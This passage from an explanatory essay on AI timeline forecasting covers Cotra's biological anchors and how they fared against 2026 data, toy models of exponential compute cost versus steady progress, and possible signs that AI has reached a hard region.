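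He compares the anchors to the brain's 20 watts. Nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, so he sees no reason why the amounts of computation should match. He argues that the evolution figure was bound to be too high, because it estimates the computation needed by a method for people who have no idea how to design a mind, and knowledge tends to increase. He also cites Charles Platt's joke that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median forecast, published in 2020, fits that pattern at about 2050.

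The energy comparison is a good argument against treating a biological estimate as the most likely compute requirement, but a weaker one against treating it as an upper bound, because better knowledge can only reduce the compute needed. Karnofsky defends the method on those grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

### How the forecast fared

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), another Astral Codex Ten post, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data. She expected effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, because each year the computation in the largest training runs rose 3.6-fold and algorithms became about three times as efficient. The post describes a gap of 12 orders of magnitude between the models of 2020 and human-level AI. Crossing it takes about 22 years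 at the rate she expected, but less than 12 at the actual rate.

Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and acknowledged she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Replacing the growth figures in a later version of her model moves its central date for AGI to 2030.

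Yudkowsky was therefore right that growing knowledge was the weak point, and to expect AI sooner than 2050. But he expected researchers to find a very different method, and so far most of the progress has come from larger and more efficient versions of the methods Cotra had in mind. Her choice of anchor mattered less than either side supposed. According to the post, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model trained on examples lasting hours to days, barely changes the result.

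### When exponential cost looks like steady progress

At these growth rates, AI progress can continue even if the compute it requires grows exponentially. Suppose AI capability comes in levels, and each level takes twice as much compute to reach as the one before. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI would advance at a steady rate of about 3.3 levels a year, because a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings.

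| Cost of each level compared with the last | Levels gained per year | Years to gain ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 3 |
| 10 times | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 0.33 | 30 |

A program that solves SAT by trying every setting of the variables improves in the same way. With ten times as much computing each year, it can handle about 3.3 more variables a year. If it can manage 60 variables today, it will need about 280 years to reach 1,000. Its progress is just as steady, but too slow for anyone who needs to solve a 1,000-variable formula. Whether exponential growth in the required computing matters therefore depends on how many levels away the target is, which we can't learn from complexity theory.

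The straight line also depends on rapid growth in effective compute. Part of that growth comes from companies spending more on each training run, which cannot continue forever. If only algorithms kept improving, at threefold a year, the rate in the first row of the table would fall from 3.3 levels a year to about 1.6. AI that speeds up its own development could raise the rate again, though Naam argued that this effect would be small.

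### The evidence of 2026

So far, AI progress has looked more like the straight line than like a wall. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, had mostly held as of 2026. The post finds only two sharp bends in AI's history. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and the length of tasks models can handle began rising faster around 2024, when developers let models compute for longer before answering.

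METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. When the post appeared, models could do most tasks that take a person seconds and a growing share of those that take hours, and they could almost do tasks that take a full day. The post also cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI will need to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself.

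How soon that happens depends on how much the resources needed grow with each further step. Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take three months, or about 60 working days, requires about six doublings. If each doubling were one level in the example above and needed twice the resources of the last, AI would get there in less than two years. If each needed a thousand times the resources of the last, it would take about 18 years. Nobody knows how fast the resources needed actually grow for tasks of that length.

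The post also finds that AI's help with its own development had barely begun to affect the pace of progress. AI may well improve quickly at research tasks for some time before research as a whole speeds up much. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Even if AI did 80% of the work, the speed-up would be fivefold at most, and checking the AI's work would reduce it further.

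Forecasts have nevertheless moved earlier. By 2022 Cotra had brought her own forecast forward to 2040, and the post puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Most people who still expect later dates think today's methods will stop working. In effect, they predict a hard region, where each further gain takes far more resources than the last.

The earlier dates depend on there being no such region just ahead. Recent trends are a much more direct basis for a forecast than a comparison with nematodes, but they cover only a few years. No theorem in complexity theory supports or contradicts these dates.

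### Signs of a hard region

A shortage of chips or money would also slow AI progress, so a slowdown alone would not show that AI had reached a hard region. The evidence would be stronger if each tenfold increase in effective compute brought a smaller gain than the one before, over several generations of models and on tests where scores are not already near the maximum. In the example, each new level would then take ten or a thousand times as much compute as the last, instead of twice as much.

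Another sign would be a failure to improve on long tasks. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it completes half of all three-hour tasks, that chance is about 21% an hour. To complete half of all 30-hour tasks, it would have to cut that to about 2.3%. If the error rate keeps falling, agents will be able to complete longer tasks, but if it stays the same while models grow, something about reliability is hard for current methods.

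Even after a long plateau, an ability may still be learnable. Networks learning parities can seem stuck for most of a training run and then suddenly succeed, and training on intermediate steps can make the same task easy. Researchers would need to try different training data and methods, as well as larger models, before concluding that an ability is out of reach.

Because AI's abilities are uneven, an average score can rise steadily while one necessary ability does not improve at all, which makes a hard region easy to miss. Suppose a project needs two kinds of research task, and an agent succeeds at 80% of one but only 25% of the other. If the 25% hardly moved through several generations of stronger models while the 80% approached 100%, that would be better evidence of a hard region than a dip in the average. Human-level AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its arrival depends on whichever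 necessary ability takes longest to develop. Large effects on science or the economy could come much earlier, with people doing the tasks AI can't.
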